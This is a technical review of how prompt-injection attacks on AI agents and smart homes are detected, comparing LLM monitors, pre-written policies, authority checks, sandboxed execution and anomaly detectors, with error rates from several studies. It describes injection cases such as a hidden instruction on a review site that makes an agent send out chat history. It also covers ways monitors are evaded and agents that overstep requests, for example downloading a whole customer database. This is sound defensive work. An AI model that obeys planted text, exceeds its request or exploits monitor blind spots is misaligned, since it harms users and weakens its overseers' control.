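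Claude Code goes further by handling most alarms without a person. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer way. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If each harmless call had an independent 0.4 percent chance of being blocked, about a third of harmless 100-call sessions would contain a block, but only about six in a million would contain three in a row. The real rate of three in a row is probably much higher, since an agent may respond to a false alarm by trying something similar, which may also be blocked. Anthropic does not report how often sessions reach these limits. The method depends on blocking each suspicious call before it runs. If the detector only recorded alarms and waited for a third one, an agent could unlock a front door with a single call and never trigger a response.

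An operator can also avoid checking actions that can do little harm. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a classifier check, and edit files within the user's project, where version control makes changes easy to review. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions with outside effects. If 80 percent of the invented company's calls could safely skip the check, a false-positive rate of 1 percent would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000, and precision would rise from 0.9 to 4.3 percent.

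This calculation assumes that none of the 100 malicious calls skip the check. Anthropic gives no figures for how many false alarms its own exemptions prevent or how many attacks they let through. A smart home could exempt reading a thermometer and still check every attempt to unlock a door or create an automation.

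## Judging an action against the task instead of past behaviour

An action that needs checking must be judged against some standard, and past behaviour can't always supply one. In the earlier example of the email to a new accountant, the action looked either rare or common in the office assistant's log, depending on how the detector grouped old sessions. The user had asked for exactly that email, so comparing the action with the request shows that it fits, without using a log. A language model can make this comparison for each action as the agent works, or a program can turn the request into a list of permitted actions before the agent starts.

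### A language model as the judge

AlignmentCheck, the LLM monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, is part of LlamaFirewall, a free set of security tools. The set also includes PromptGuard 2, which looks for typical injection phrases in incoming text, and CodeShield, which looks for security flaws in code that the agent writes (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025).

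According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* page, the monitor uses few-shot prompting, which means that a general-purpose language model receives instructions and a few worked examples. It needs no training on the agent's past traces. A check has four steps:

1. The monitor receives the user's request and the trace so far, including the agent's written reasoning.
2. The language model writes an observation, which describes what the agent has just done.
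3. It writes a thought about how this relates to the request.
4. It concludes "true" if the agent has departed from the request and "false" if not. LlamaFirewall converts the conclusion into a score and a decision.

Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial* shows a monitor's output for an agent that had to book an appointment and send a confirmation email. The agent did both, then tried to attach a malicious file to the email. The monitor accepted the first two actions but flagged the attachment, returning a score of 1 and a decision that a person had to step in.

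Other monitors output a confidence score. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* page, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent calls a weather tool. The monitor's confidence that something is wrong is 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.7. The monitor is also supposed to accept clumsy actions that are reasonable for the user's goal, since flagging every detour would cause false alarms.

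A monitor that can read the agent's reasoning can raise an alarm earlier. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a travel agent that reads a review site with a hidden instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an attacker. AlignmentCheck is supposed to stop the agent when it starts on the summary, before it contacts the attacker's server. A monitor that received only tool calls would have no sign of the attack until the agent tried to send the data. This example illustrates the design and is not a test result.

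*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the research, reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83 percent of attacks in a private Meta dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, that rate was between 3.8 and 31 percent, so Meta's figure probably doesn't hold for every agent. Chennabasappa and colleagues themselves call AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

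### A policy written before the agent reads anything

An LLM monitor makes a new judgement at every step, often after the agent has read an attacker's text. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, move the judgement to the start of the task. Their system, Conseca, works as follows:

1. The user gives the agent a task. A separate language model receives the request, the documentation of the tools and some trusted context, which the developer selects. In the prototype, this includes email addresses and file names but not the text of emails or files.
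2. The model writes a policy. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it and what the arguments must look like, and gives a reason in plain language.
3. The agent begins to work and may now read untrusted text. Whenever it proposes an action, ordinary code compares the action with the policy. No language model takes part in this comparison, so a planted instruction can't influence it.
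4. If the code denies the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The task fails if this keeps happening.

In the paper's main example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting emails. It allows sending one if the sender contains "alice", the recipient contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent".

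Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email from an employee that asked for all emails about urgent security vulnerabilities to go to employee@work.com. The table applies both methods to Alice's task. The LLM monitor entries are what a good monitor should decide, and the policy entries follow from the rules above.

| Proposed action | LLM monitor | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a colleague, subject "urgent: server down" | Allow | Allow |
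| Reply to a colleague, subject "server down" | Allow | Deny |
| Delete an email after replying to it | Flag | Deny |
| Send the vulnerability emails to an outside address | Flag | Deny |
| Send them to employee@work.com, subject "urgent vulnerabilities" | Flag | Allow |

The policy is wrong in the second and last rows. It treats the word "urgent" in the subject line as a sign of an urgent reply, so it blocks a legitimate reply and lets the planted instruction through. The recipient rule also has a gap, because its pattern, as printed, can match any part of the address. The outside address "bob@work.com.example.net" would therefore pass. Ordinary code enforces a policy exactly, including its mistakes. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language for the rules because such text patterns are hard to get right.

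In the experiment, Conseca did better than the printed policy suggests. It refused to forward the emails in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out any request in an urgent email. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when its task was only to sort the inbox.

Conseca made the agent somewhat less useful. Across five runs of 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed rule that forbade only deletion, but that rule didn't stop the forwarding. It completed none under a rule that forbade all changes. Some tasks failed because Conseca denied steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a current model might recover more easily. The evidence on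 security comes from a single planted email, so the study is more a demonstration of Conseca than a measurement of how well it prevents attacks.

A policy written in advance also can't depend on information that the agent has yet to read. In the plumber example, when the resident only asks what is in the calendar, the policy can forbid unlocking the door, and the planted instruction fails. When the resident asks the assistant to unlock the door if the plumber is due, the policy has to permit unlocking whether or not the plumber is due. If the resident writes "deal with whatever is in my calendar", the policy must either permit almost anything or forbid what the resident wants.

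### Checking authority at every step

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, start from the principle that text an agent reads may inform its decisions but can't authorise them. Only the user's task, a trusted policy or the user's explicit consent can do that. In their notation, an action aᵢ must satisfy

Execute(aᵢ) ⇒ Justified(aᵢ | task and policy, history),

and it isn't enough that something in the history suggested the action. An email can tell Alice's agent that a colleague has a new address, but it can't authorise the agent to send vulnerability reports there.

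AIRGuard checks each tool call before it runs:

1. It converts the call into a standard form, which contains the type of action, the target, the expected effect and the document or tool result that prompted the agent to propose it.
2. It compares this with the agent's current authority, which specifies who granted it, for which actions and targets, and for how long. The authority for a single step can be narrower than that for the whole task but never wider.
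3. For sensitive actions, it estimates the risk. For example, it may inspect a script to find out whether the script reads passwords. A high risk leads to a stricter response, but a low risk can't make up for missing authority.
4. It compares the call with the earlier ones. Reading a password file and contacting a server may each be acceptable, whereas doing one after the other may not be.
5. It chooses a response, from allowing the call to blocking it.

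Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on DTAP-150, a benchmark with 100 malicious and 50 benign tasks in areas such as finance and law. All values are percentages.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, AIRGuard | Benign tasks completed, no defence | Benign tasks completed, AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 6 | 94 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 1 | 90 | 72 |
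| GPT-5.4-mini | 22 | 4 | 86 | 75 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27 | 3 | 90 | 78 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard prevented six of 100 attacks, but the agent completed nine fewer of the 50 legitimate tasks. If one task in 100 were an attack, AIRGuard would prevent about six attacks in 10,000 tasks, and the agent would complete almost 1,800 fewer legitimate tasks. The trade-off was much better on AgentTrap, a benchmark of malicious add-ons for agents, where successful attacks on the same model fell from 36.3 to 5.5 percent and completed legitimate tasks fell from 88 to 84 percent.

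The researchers also put AIRGuard's rules into the GPT-5.4-mini agent's prompt without enforcing them. Attacks then succeeded 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent without the rules and 4 percent with the full system. The agent completed no fewer benign tasks with the rules in its prompt, so enforcement caused most of both the protection and the loss of usefulness.

In some of the published case logs, AIRGuard appears to stop attacks with fairly blunt restrictions. In one case, it blocked a script that would have added a hidden note to a presentation, because the agent had authority to read, write and respond but not to run programs. The agent then reported that it couldn't complete the task. In another case, an attack aimed to produce a misleading ranking of vendors. AIRGuard denied the agent access to a list of the vendors but allowed it to read seven related documents. The attack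 failed, probably because the list was missing. An honest request for a ranking might have failed as well.

### Errors of a deployed classifier

Claude Code's auto mode uses an LLM monitor on a large scale. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans since August 2026. Anthropic instructs the monitor to read the user's requests narrowly. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. More than 20 other rules cover actions such as disabling logs or sending data to a service the user never mentioned.

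The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, far less than the 17 percent of real cases mentioned earlier, probably because sending secrets to a stranger is rarely part of a coding task. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

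Vague requests are therefore a weak point of this method. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) concentrated on them in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for tasks such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, and varied how clearly each request named its target. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions in response. Another Claude model, with human verification, judged which of these should have been blocked.

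Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (19.0 percent) and 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (19.8 percent). On these requests, it did no better than blocking a fifth of all actions at random. Part of the reason is that 93 actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts actions such as editing files within the project. But the classifier also did no better than chance on the 160 actions that did reach it, blocking 27 of 91 unwanted actions and 22 of 69 acceptable ones (calculated from the published rates).

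Ji and colleagues designed their requests to be ambiguous, so ordinary use should produce far fewer such errors. Anthropic has also improved the classifier since then. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked it with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of all Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic had never had access to some of these attacks, so the improvement isn't limited to known cases.

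Another of Anthropic's results is weak evidence that the classifier stops prompt injections. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made 720 prompt injection attempts against agents in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the same models without auto mode, which is less than one in 720. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, so the classifier had very few left to stop.

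### When the command doesn't reveal its effect

All of these systems judge an action mainly by the text of the proposed call. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this can't work. A user asks a coding agent to delete temporary files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes the standard command "make clean && make". A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same request and command can delete the temporary files in one project and the program's source code in another.

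The Caper system runs a command before judging it. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, cuts off network access, and records which files the command reads and changes. A language model then receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and a short report of the effects. If the model approves the command, the agent continues from the new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

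The researchers built 102 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair have the same request and command, but in one of them the command also destroys a file that the user needs. The table shows a language model's scores, in percent, when it was given different information.

| Information for the language model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks with a blocked command |
|---|---|---|
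| Conversation and command | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| The same, with effects predicted by a language model | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| The same, with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Without the report, the model reduced harm mostly by blocking many commands. Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them did, but it caused as many false alarms as having no report. Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's classifier model. This setup blocked commands in only 3.9 percent of the harmless tasks, but 62.7 percent of the dangerous ones ended in harm. The tests used an agent that often ran these commands without first inspecting them, and no attacker tried to deceive Caper.

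Smart homes have the same problem, since a script called "good night" might lock the front door or unlock it. Testing the script on the real door is risky, because locking the door again doesn't help if someone has already walked in. The method would be more useful for automations, because a program could run a new automation against simulated device states before it controls a real lock. The program could then report, for example, that the automation unlocks the door whenever the house is empty.

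### How well language models judge a household

An LLM monitor in a home also has to recognise which situations are abnormal. *SmartBench* (early 2026) tested 13 language models on this with 4,400 samples, half of them normal. Some samples are snapshots of 62 devices, in which an anomaly might be a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time. Others are sequences averaging 400 state changes, in which an anomaly might be a tap left running. Each sequence comes with a short description of the household, such as "family on vacation".

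According to the paper's abstract, Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 66.1 percent of the snapshots and 57.8 percent of the sequences correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The detailed results imply a slightly higher 59.5 percent for the sequences. The accuracies below are calculated from the published recall and false-positive rates. All values are percentages.

| Model | Snapshots: recall | Snapshots: false positives | Snapshots: accuracy | Sequences: recall | Sequences: false positives | Sequences: accuracy |
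|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9 | 5.5 | 81.7 | 48.8 | 22.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 29.7 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6 | 47.2 | 69.2 | 91.0 | 78.2 | 56.4 |

Gemini 2.5 had the highest F1 score on sequences, at 67.6 percent, but a detector that flagged every sample would score 66.7 percent. GPT-5 was the most accurate of these models on both types of sample, though it still missed half of the anomalous sequences and flagged more than a fifth of the normal ones.

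The models tested in SmartBench had no record of what the household normally does, whereas ARGUS trains on a week of data from each home. SmartBench therefore measures general knowledge about homes, which doesn't include the fact that a particular family airs the bedroom at midnight. In a test with only 50 samples, adding a few examples to the prompt raised the average F1 score on sequences by 7.5 points.

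These results are also out of date, since all 13 models are from 2025 or earlier and the benchmark has no results for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6. The samples don't contain a user's request, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can match an action to a task.

The PromptShield Home pilot by Zhang and colleagues does include commands. Several of its 17 filmed scenes form pairs that differ in one important respect, such as a real fall and a yoga pose. The language models carried out almost none of the necessary actions, and all of them failed to raise the alarm for the real fall. The researchers didn't run any rule-based detectors, but worked out by hand that detectors responding to a wake word, a posture or text on a screen would have acted in all 17 scenes.

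Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. Always choosing whichever method was right would give 16 correct decisions out of 17, compared with 13 for the best language model in the comparison. But by the same calculation, a system that always acts and one that never acts would together score 17 out of 17, even though neither examines the scene. The difficult part is choosing between the methods, and the researchers haven't built anything that does this. They suggest using a sensitive motion sensor to detect possible falls and then a language model to dismiss false alarms, which is reasonable but untested.

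### Cheap filters before slow reading

The same order, a sensitive filter followed by a more careful judgement, is the basis of a commercial service. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models examine all sessions and select the unusual ones.
2. A slower analysis reasons about each selected session and explains its verdict in words.
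3. A detailed inspection covers individual tool calls, including their arguments and earlier values.

The service looks for problems such as misused tools, abused privileges, agents that abandon their role and runaway use of computing power. Customers have to request access and turn the service on for each agent, and the logs must include the agent's inputs and outputs. Google Cloud's overview gives no error rates.

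The invented company from the previous section, which has 20,000 sessions a day, 100 of them with an attack, shows what layers can achieve. Suppose a filter that needs little compute selects 80 percent of the attacked sessions and 5 percent of the benign ones, or 80 + 995 = 1,075 sessions. A language model then reads these and flags 90 percent of the attacked ones and 5 percent of the benign ones, or 72 + 50 = 122 sessions, which gives a precision of 59 percent.

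If the language model read all 20,000 sessions instead, it would catch 90 attacks and raise 995 false alarms, for a precision of 8 percent. Adding the filter cuts the reading by about 95 percent and removes most of the false alarms, but the system misses 18 more attacks. This assumes that the two layers make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same harmless sessions, precision will be lower.

Later layers cannot catch an attack that the filter misses. A filter based on past behaviour also brings back the problem of new tools and tasks. After a change of tools, it may select nearly every session, so filtering saves almost nothing. And if a planted instruction leads to an ordinary sequence of calls, as in the plumber example, the filter may not pass the session to the layer that could compare it with the request.

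### Before the call or after the session

Google Cloud's service analyses logs separately from the running agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down. But it can only report an attack that has already begun, and perhaps finished. That is soon enough to withdraw the agent's access, delete a planted rule from its memory or warn other users, but too late to stop the agent from unlocking a door.

A check run after the session can use the complete trace. *AgentTracer* (2026) does this to identify the outside text that misled an agent. In a test on 100 sessions without attacks, it compared 394 steps with the user's intent and flagged 38. On review, 25 of these were real departures from the request that no attacker had caused. The other 13 were false alarms, or 3.5 percent of the 369 legitimate steps, so up to 13 of the 100 sessions contained a false alarm. The system reduces the effect of isolated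 errors by reporting an attack only if it can trace a path from an outside source to the suspicious action.

A check before each call can prevent harm, but it can use only the trace so far, and the agent has to wait for the result. Caper's decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds, plus about half a second to run an approved command in the sandbox. This delay is acceptable for a software build, but a resident who asks for the lights to be turned on would notice it.

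When one Claude Code agent delegates work to another, the classifier checks the assignment first, then reviews the second agent's full history once the work is done. If something looks wrong, it adds a warning to the results.

### Logging, asking and blocking

AIRGuard can respond to a call in seven ways: allow it, allow and record it, ask the user, inspect it further, run it in isolation, quarantine it or block it. Most systems use fewer, but the choice of response matters as much as the detector's accuracy.

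False alarms do the least harm when actions are only logged, because logging interrupts nobody. To judge a logged action against its task, an investigator has to know which request it belonged to. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), each event in Claude Code's exported logs includes the identifier of the user's prompt. Home Assistant's record of an unlocked door has no such link to a conversation.

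Asking the user works best when questions are rare and cover a whole decision. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to run a single command but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, so the difference isn't only due to users paying them more attention. The difference still supports Conseca's option of showing the user the policy for a task once, in plain language, instead of asking about every action.

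Blocking protects even an inattentive user, and a good explanation can make a false alarm less disruptive. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a program that was supposed to copy files to a test folder also overwrote the source code. Caper blocked it and gave the agent the reason, and the agent then copied the files itself. Letting the agent repair the damage afterwards worked less well. When a system showed the agent a summary of the changes after each command, the agent undid the changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 35 percent of the tasks still ended in harm.

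The safest response also depends on what happens if the system does nothing. Claude Code stops altogether after repeated blocks if no user is there to ask, which at worst leaves a coding task unfinished. A home assistant that blocks an emergency call after a fall, or waits for the person who fell to answer, could do more harm than one that raises a false alarm.

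## What the detector has to trust

An attacker who can falsify a detector's input doesn't need to defeat its model of normal behaviour. Rieger and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker can't run code on the devices, fake or suppress status updates, or tamper with ARGUS itself. They also assume that the home is uncompromised during the week of training. The attacker they consider controls part of the control plane, such as a phone app or a manufacturer's cloud service, and can send any command through it.

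### Sensors that report the truth

In the invented three-device home, the break-in scored 0.0213 because the door unlocked while the presence sensor reported an empty house. If the attacker could also fake the resident's arrival, the record would match the homecoming, which scored only 0.0005.

This assumption may not hold even in the test homes. Three of the five had a smartphone tracker, and Rieger and colleagues include malware on the resident's phone among the attacks they consider. ARGUS can also collect device states through manufacturers' cloud services, which the attacker may control.

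The paper is also inconsistent on this point, because its list of test attacks includes faked and suppressed events. For example, it describes leaving the door open in an empty home by suppressing the report that the resident has left, forging an unlock command, or suppressing the lock command. The results don't show which of these methods the team used.

In another test, the team added random errors to the readings of one device at a time in Home 1. At the strongest of six error levels, about 16 percent of the altered events raised an alarm, and another 16 percent would have affected the threshold without raising one. Rieger and colleagues conclude that an attacker would arouse suspicion before doing much damage to the threshold. Because the errors were random, however, the test is weak evidence about an attacker who chooses the false readings.

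### A training week without attacks

Rieger and colleagues write that an attacker who is present from the start of training can carry out any attack unnoticed. They also tested what happens if only a few attacks get into the training data, by adding flickering lights to the data from Home 5. They chose this attack because it had the lowest reconstruction errors and was therefore the hardest to distinguish from normal life. ARGUS still detected the flickering as long as the added events made up less than 0.6 percent of the training data. According to the paper, an attacker would have to repeat the attack 42 times to exceed this limit.

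Residents would probably notice their lights flickering six times a day for a week, but they would be less likely to notice a door unlocking while they are out. The experiment didn't include that attack. Unlocking a door also produces fewer events than flickering a light, so the figures of 0.6 percent and 42 repetitions may not apply to it.

Newer detectors still rely on the same assumption. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) presents a system that uses a language model to investigate attacks on computers. The paper assumes that the training data come from a trusted environment and that nobody manipulates the language model. Dang likewise assumes that Praetor's training traces are free of attacks.

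### Text written by strangers

Attacking an agent can require less access than attacking a smart home, because much of an agent's context is text that strangers can write. Sequeira and colleagues label each tool that fetches information as trusted or untrusted. In an email program, they trust the tools that fetch contacts and drafts, which the program manages itself, but not those that fetch emails and attachments, which can come from anyone. This works only if someone labels each tool correctly. They might wrongly trust a calendar tool because a calendar looks like the user's own data, but in the attack on Gemini, a stranger had written the event title.

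An outsider has different degrees of control over different parts of a trace:

| Part of the trace | Who produces it | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text and length of an email, web page or document | Its author | Write it directly |
| Tool names, arguments and order of calls | The agent | Influence them through planted text |
| The agent's explanation of its reasoning or sources | The agent | Influence it through planted text |
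| The user's request | The user | Nothing, unless the user pastes in outside text |
| Time of a call and the tool that returned a result | The software that runs the tools | Nothing, unless they break into that software |

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much it matters what a detector relies on. They replayed recorded agent runs from public benchmarks and checked them against fixed rules. Some of these rules check where a value, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. A single planted line defeated a simple version of this origin check in 94 to 99 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

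The researchers then tied each value to the recorded lookup that produced it. The planted line no longer worked, and the check caught as many attacks as before without raising more false alarms. This protects against false claims about where a value came from, but not against an attacker who can change the entry the agent looks up, for example in a shared address book.

### Attacks that resemble normal work

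An attacker can also leave the record intact and keep to familiar patterns. Wagner and Soto studied this in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), which looked at detectors that monitor system calls. These are a program's requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. A typical detector stored every sequence of six consecutive calls from normal operation and treated any other sequence as suspicious. Praetor applies much the same principle to tool calls.

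Wagner and Soto adapted an existing attack so that a published detector no longer detected it. They assumed that attackers know how the detector works and can roughly predict what behavior it classifies as normal, because the same software behaves similarly on different machines. They also warned that attackers would routinely adapt to any detector that came into wide use.

Their attacker had full control of a program. An attacker who plants text in an email has to get a language model to make particular calls, which is harder to do precisely. But some attacks on agents don't need to be disguised, because the harmful action is already part of a normal workflow, as in the plumber example.

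Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only Praetor's included attackers who adapt to the detector. Dang first simulated an attacker who knew some of the benign traces used to build the customer-service agent's profile. No attacks succeeded when the attacker knew 10 percent of the traces, 0.3 percent succeeded at 50 percent, and 0.8 percent at 90 percent. In a second test, the attacker had 100 tries per target and learned after each one whether Praetor had allowed the call. The attacker discovered 88 percent of the permitted next steps, but only 1.2 percent of the attacks succeeded.

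The permitted order of calls therefore can't be kept secret. Most of the protection came from the limits on arguments. In a separate test, Praetor missed 18 percent of reworded arguments, but only 0.4 percent with exact lists of permitted values. That improvement depends on someone having identified every sensitive argument beforehand. These are good results, but they come from an agent with a settled workflow.

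### When the usual behaviour is the problem

A learned profile may detect a hijacked agent, because such an agent usually departs from its past behaviour. If an agent oversteps in its ordinary sessions, the profile learns the overstepping as normal. In the same way, ARGUS learns to treat heating with the windows open as normal in a household that always does it.

Suppose an AI office assistant needs ten addresses for a mailing. In 380 of the 400 sessions used to train the detector, the assistant downloaded the whole customer database for this task, and in the other 20 it fetched only the ten addresses. Then p(download everything | mailing) is 0.95 and p(fetch ten addresses | mailing) is 0.05. A detector that flags any action with a probability below 0.1 would accept the excessive download and raise an alarm when the assistant behaved properly.

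Such behaviour can get into training data even without an attacker. For example, a profile trained on the attack-free sessions in the AgentTracer test would include the 25 steps that departed from the user's request.

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, reports a related limit in the summary of a conference talk. It compared 656 runs of Claude models with a baseline of clean runs, using only the number, order and variety of tool calls. On well-defined tasks, every flagged run involved misbehaviour. On vague tasks the method failed, and 30 percent of the misbehaving runs looked normal until someone compared their outputs. The summary does not report recall for the well-defined tasks, and someone first had to establish which runs were clean.

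A monitor that compares each action with the user's request can catch an agent that habitually oversteps. If a user asks for ten addresses and the agent downloads the whole database, the download exceeds the request no matter how often the agent has done it before.

### When the model changes

A profile of a well-behaved agent can become outdated when the agent's operator or provider replaces its language model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, using three open-weight models in 5,760 runs. Each agent had to make decisions under rules from regulated fields, sometimes while a manager pressed it to break them. The main comparison changed only the model and kept the role description, stored memories and tasks the same.

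To separate a real change from chance, the researchers also ran each model twice with the same set-up. They counted a replacement as a change in behaviour if

|rate(new model) − rate(old model)| > |rate(old model, second run) − rate(old model, first run)|,

where the rate is the share of decisions that followed the rules. The confidence interval for the difference between the models also had to exclude zero.

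Some replacements changed the agent's behaviour by this standard and others didn't. Asking the agents whether they would follow the rules didn't reveal the difference, because all three models answered that they would. The study is only indirect evidence about how an ordinary update would affect tool calls, because it compared models from different developers and measured choices from a list of options. But an operator could apply the same test to a detector, by checking whether its false-positive rate changes more after an update than it does between two runs of the old model.

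The operator may not know that anything has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an even sharper change in GPT-4o, which served as an evaluator for agents that adapt themselves. With the same protocol and a date-stamped model name, its measured influence averaged 1.18 in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation. Eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the experiment, so this case needs confirmation.

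Smaller changes can affect a detector that examines arguments. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one Claude model wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Either change could push an argument outside the limits the detector has learned, even though the agent is doing the same job.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when an agent's model version changes, the operator should suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and restore the agent only after building and validating a new one. The detector's own models can change too, and Dang notes that replacing the one that computes Praetor's embeddings makes all the stored embeddings useless. None of these studies measured how much a model update changes a detector's false-positive rate.

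### Logs that the agent can't rewrite

A gateway between the agent and its tools can record each call independently of the agent's own account. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) also sends the events to an isolated logging environment, where a deterministic filter picks out pending actions for a language model, which checks them and can block them.

Each entry in Praetor's log contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone checking the log can detect an altered or deleted entry. Someone with full control of the computer could still hide the tampering by recomputing the hashes, unless the operator has published the latest hash elsewhere. Dang's design includes publishing the hash, but the open-source version leaves this step out. The log records only blocked calls, so it has no entry for an attack that Praetor missed.

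Such protection seems to be uncommon. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) compared systems that record agent traces and found no mention of signatures or other protection against tampering in the systems' descriptions. Even a perfectly protected log would preserve a stranger's false statement, and it would lack any steps that bypass the gateway, such as the unlogged memory searches in Leong's study. The best evidence for independent records is the experiment by Kekatos and colleagues, where linking a value to its recorded lookup stopped the tested attack.

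### Reviewing the training data

Dang recommends collecting traces in an isolated test environment with prepared requests to keep attacks out of the profile. But real users may phrase their requests less predictably, so a profile built this way could cause more false alarms once the agent is in use.

Reviewing real traces is an alternative, but it takes time. Dang recommends about 5,000 traces before Praetor starts blocking calls. Reviewing them at 90 seconds each, the time Dang allows for approving a new sequence, would take 125 hours. The reviewers would also have to recognise overstepping, and Dang didn't test how many bad traces they would miss. They might miss many, since the Claude Code testers let most of the clearly dangerous commands through.

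### Fixed rules for dangerous actions

A fixed rule doesn't depend on the agent's past behavior. Rieger and colleagues suggest adding such rules to ARGUS for specific situations, such as heating with the windows open, but they didn't test this.

Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules, which cover deletion, disabling protection, payments, sending data out, and controlling devices or changing settings. Each rule has the same form:

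for every action a: risky(a) → approved(a) at some earlier time.

On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks but also 29.3 percent of benign runs. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, fewer than one in 20 alarms would correspond to an actual attack. Results varied widely by application. In banking, the rules flagged 97 percent of successful attacks and 79 percent of benign runs, because honest customers also make payments.

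The main cause is that AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the rules flag risky actions whether or not the user wanted them. The source of an approval also matters. In one attack from another benchmark, the agent called a tool whose name contained "confirm" before a deletion. The rules treated the tool's name as approval and raised no alarm, although there was no evidence that a person had confirmed anything.

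Few actions in a home need such a rule. If residents ask an assistant to unlock the front door once a day, requiring confirmation on their phone adds one tap a day. The rule works from the first day and with any language model. But the confirmation has to reach the lock by a route that the agent can't use. If the phone has malware on it, the confirmation is no more trustworthy than the unlock command.
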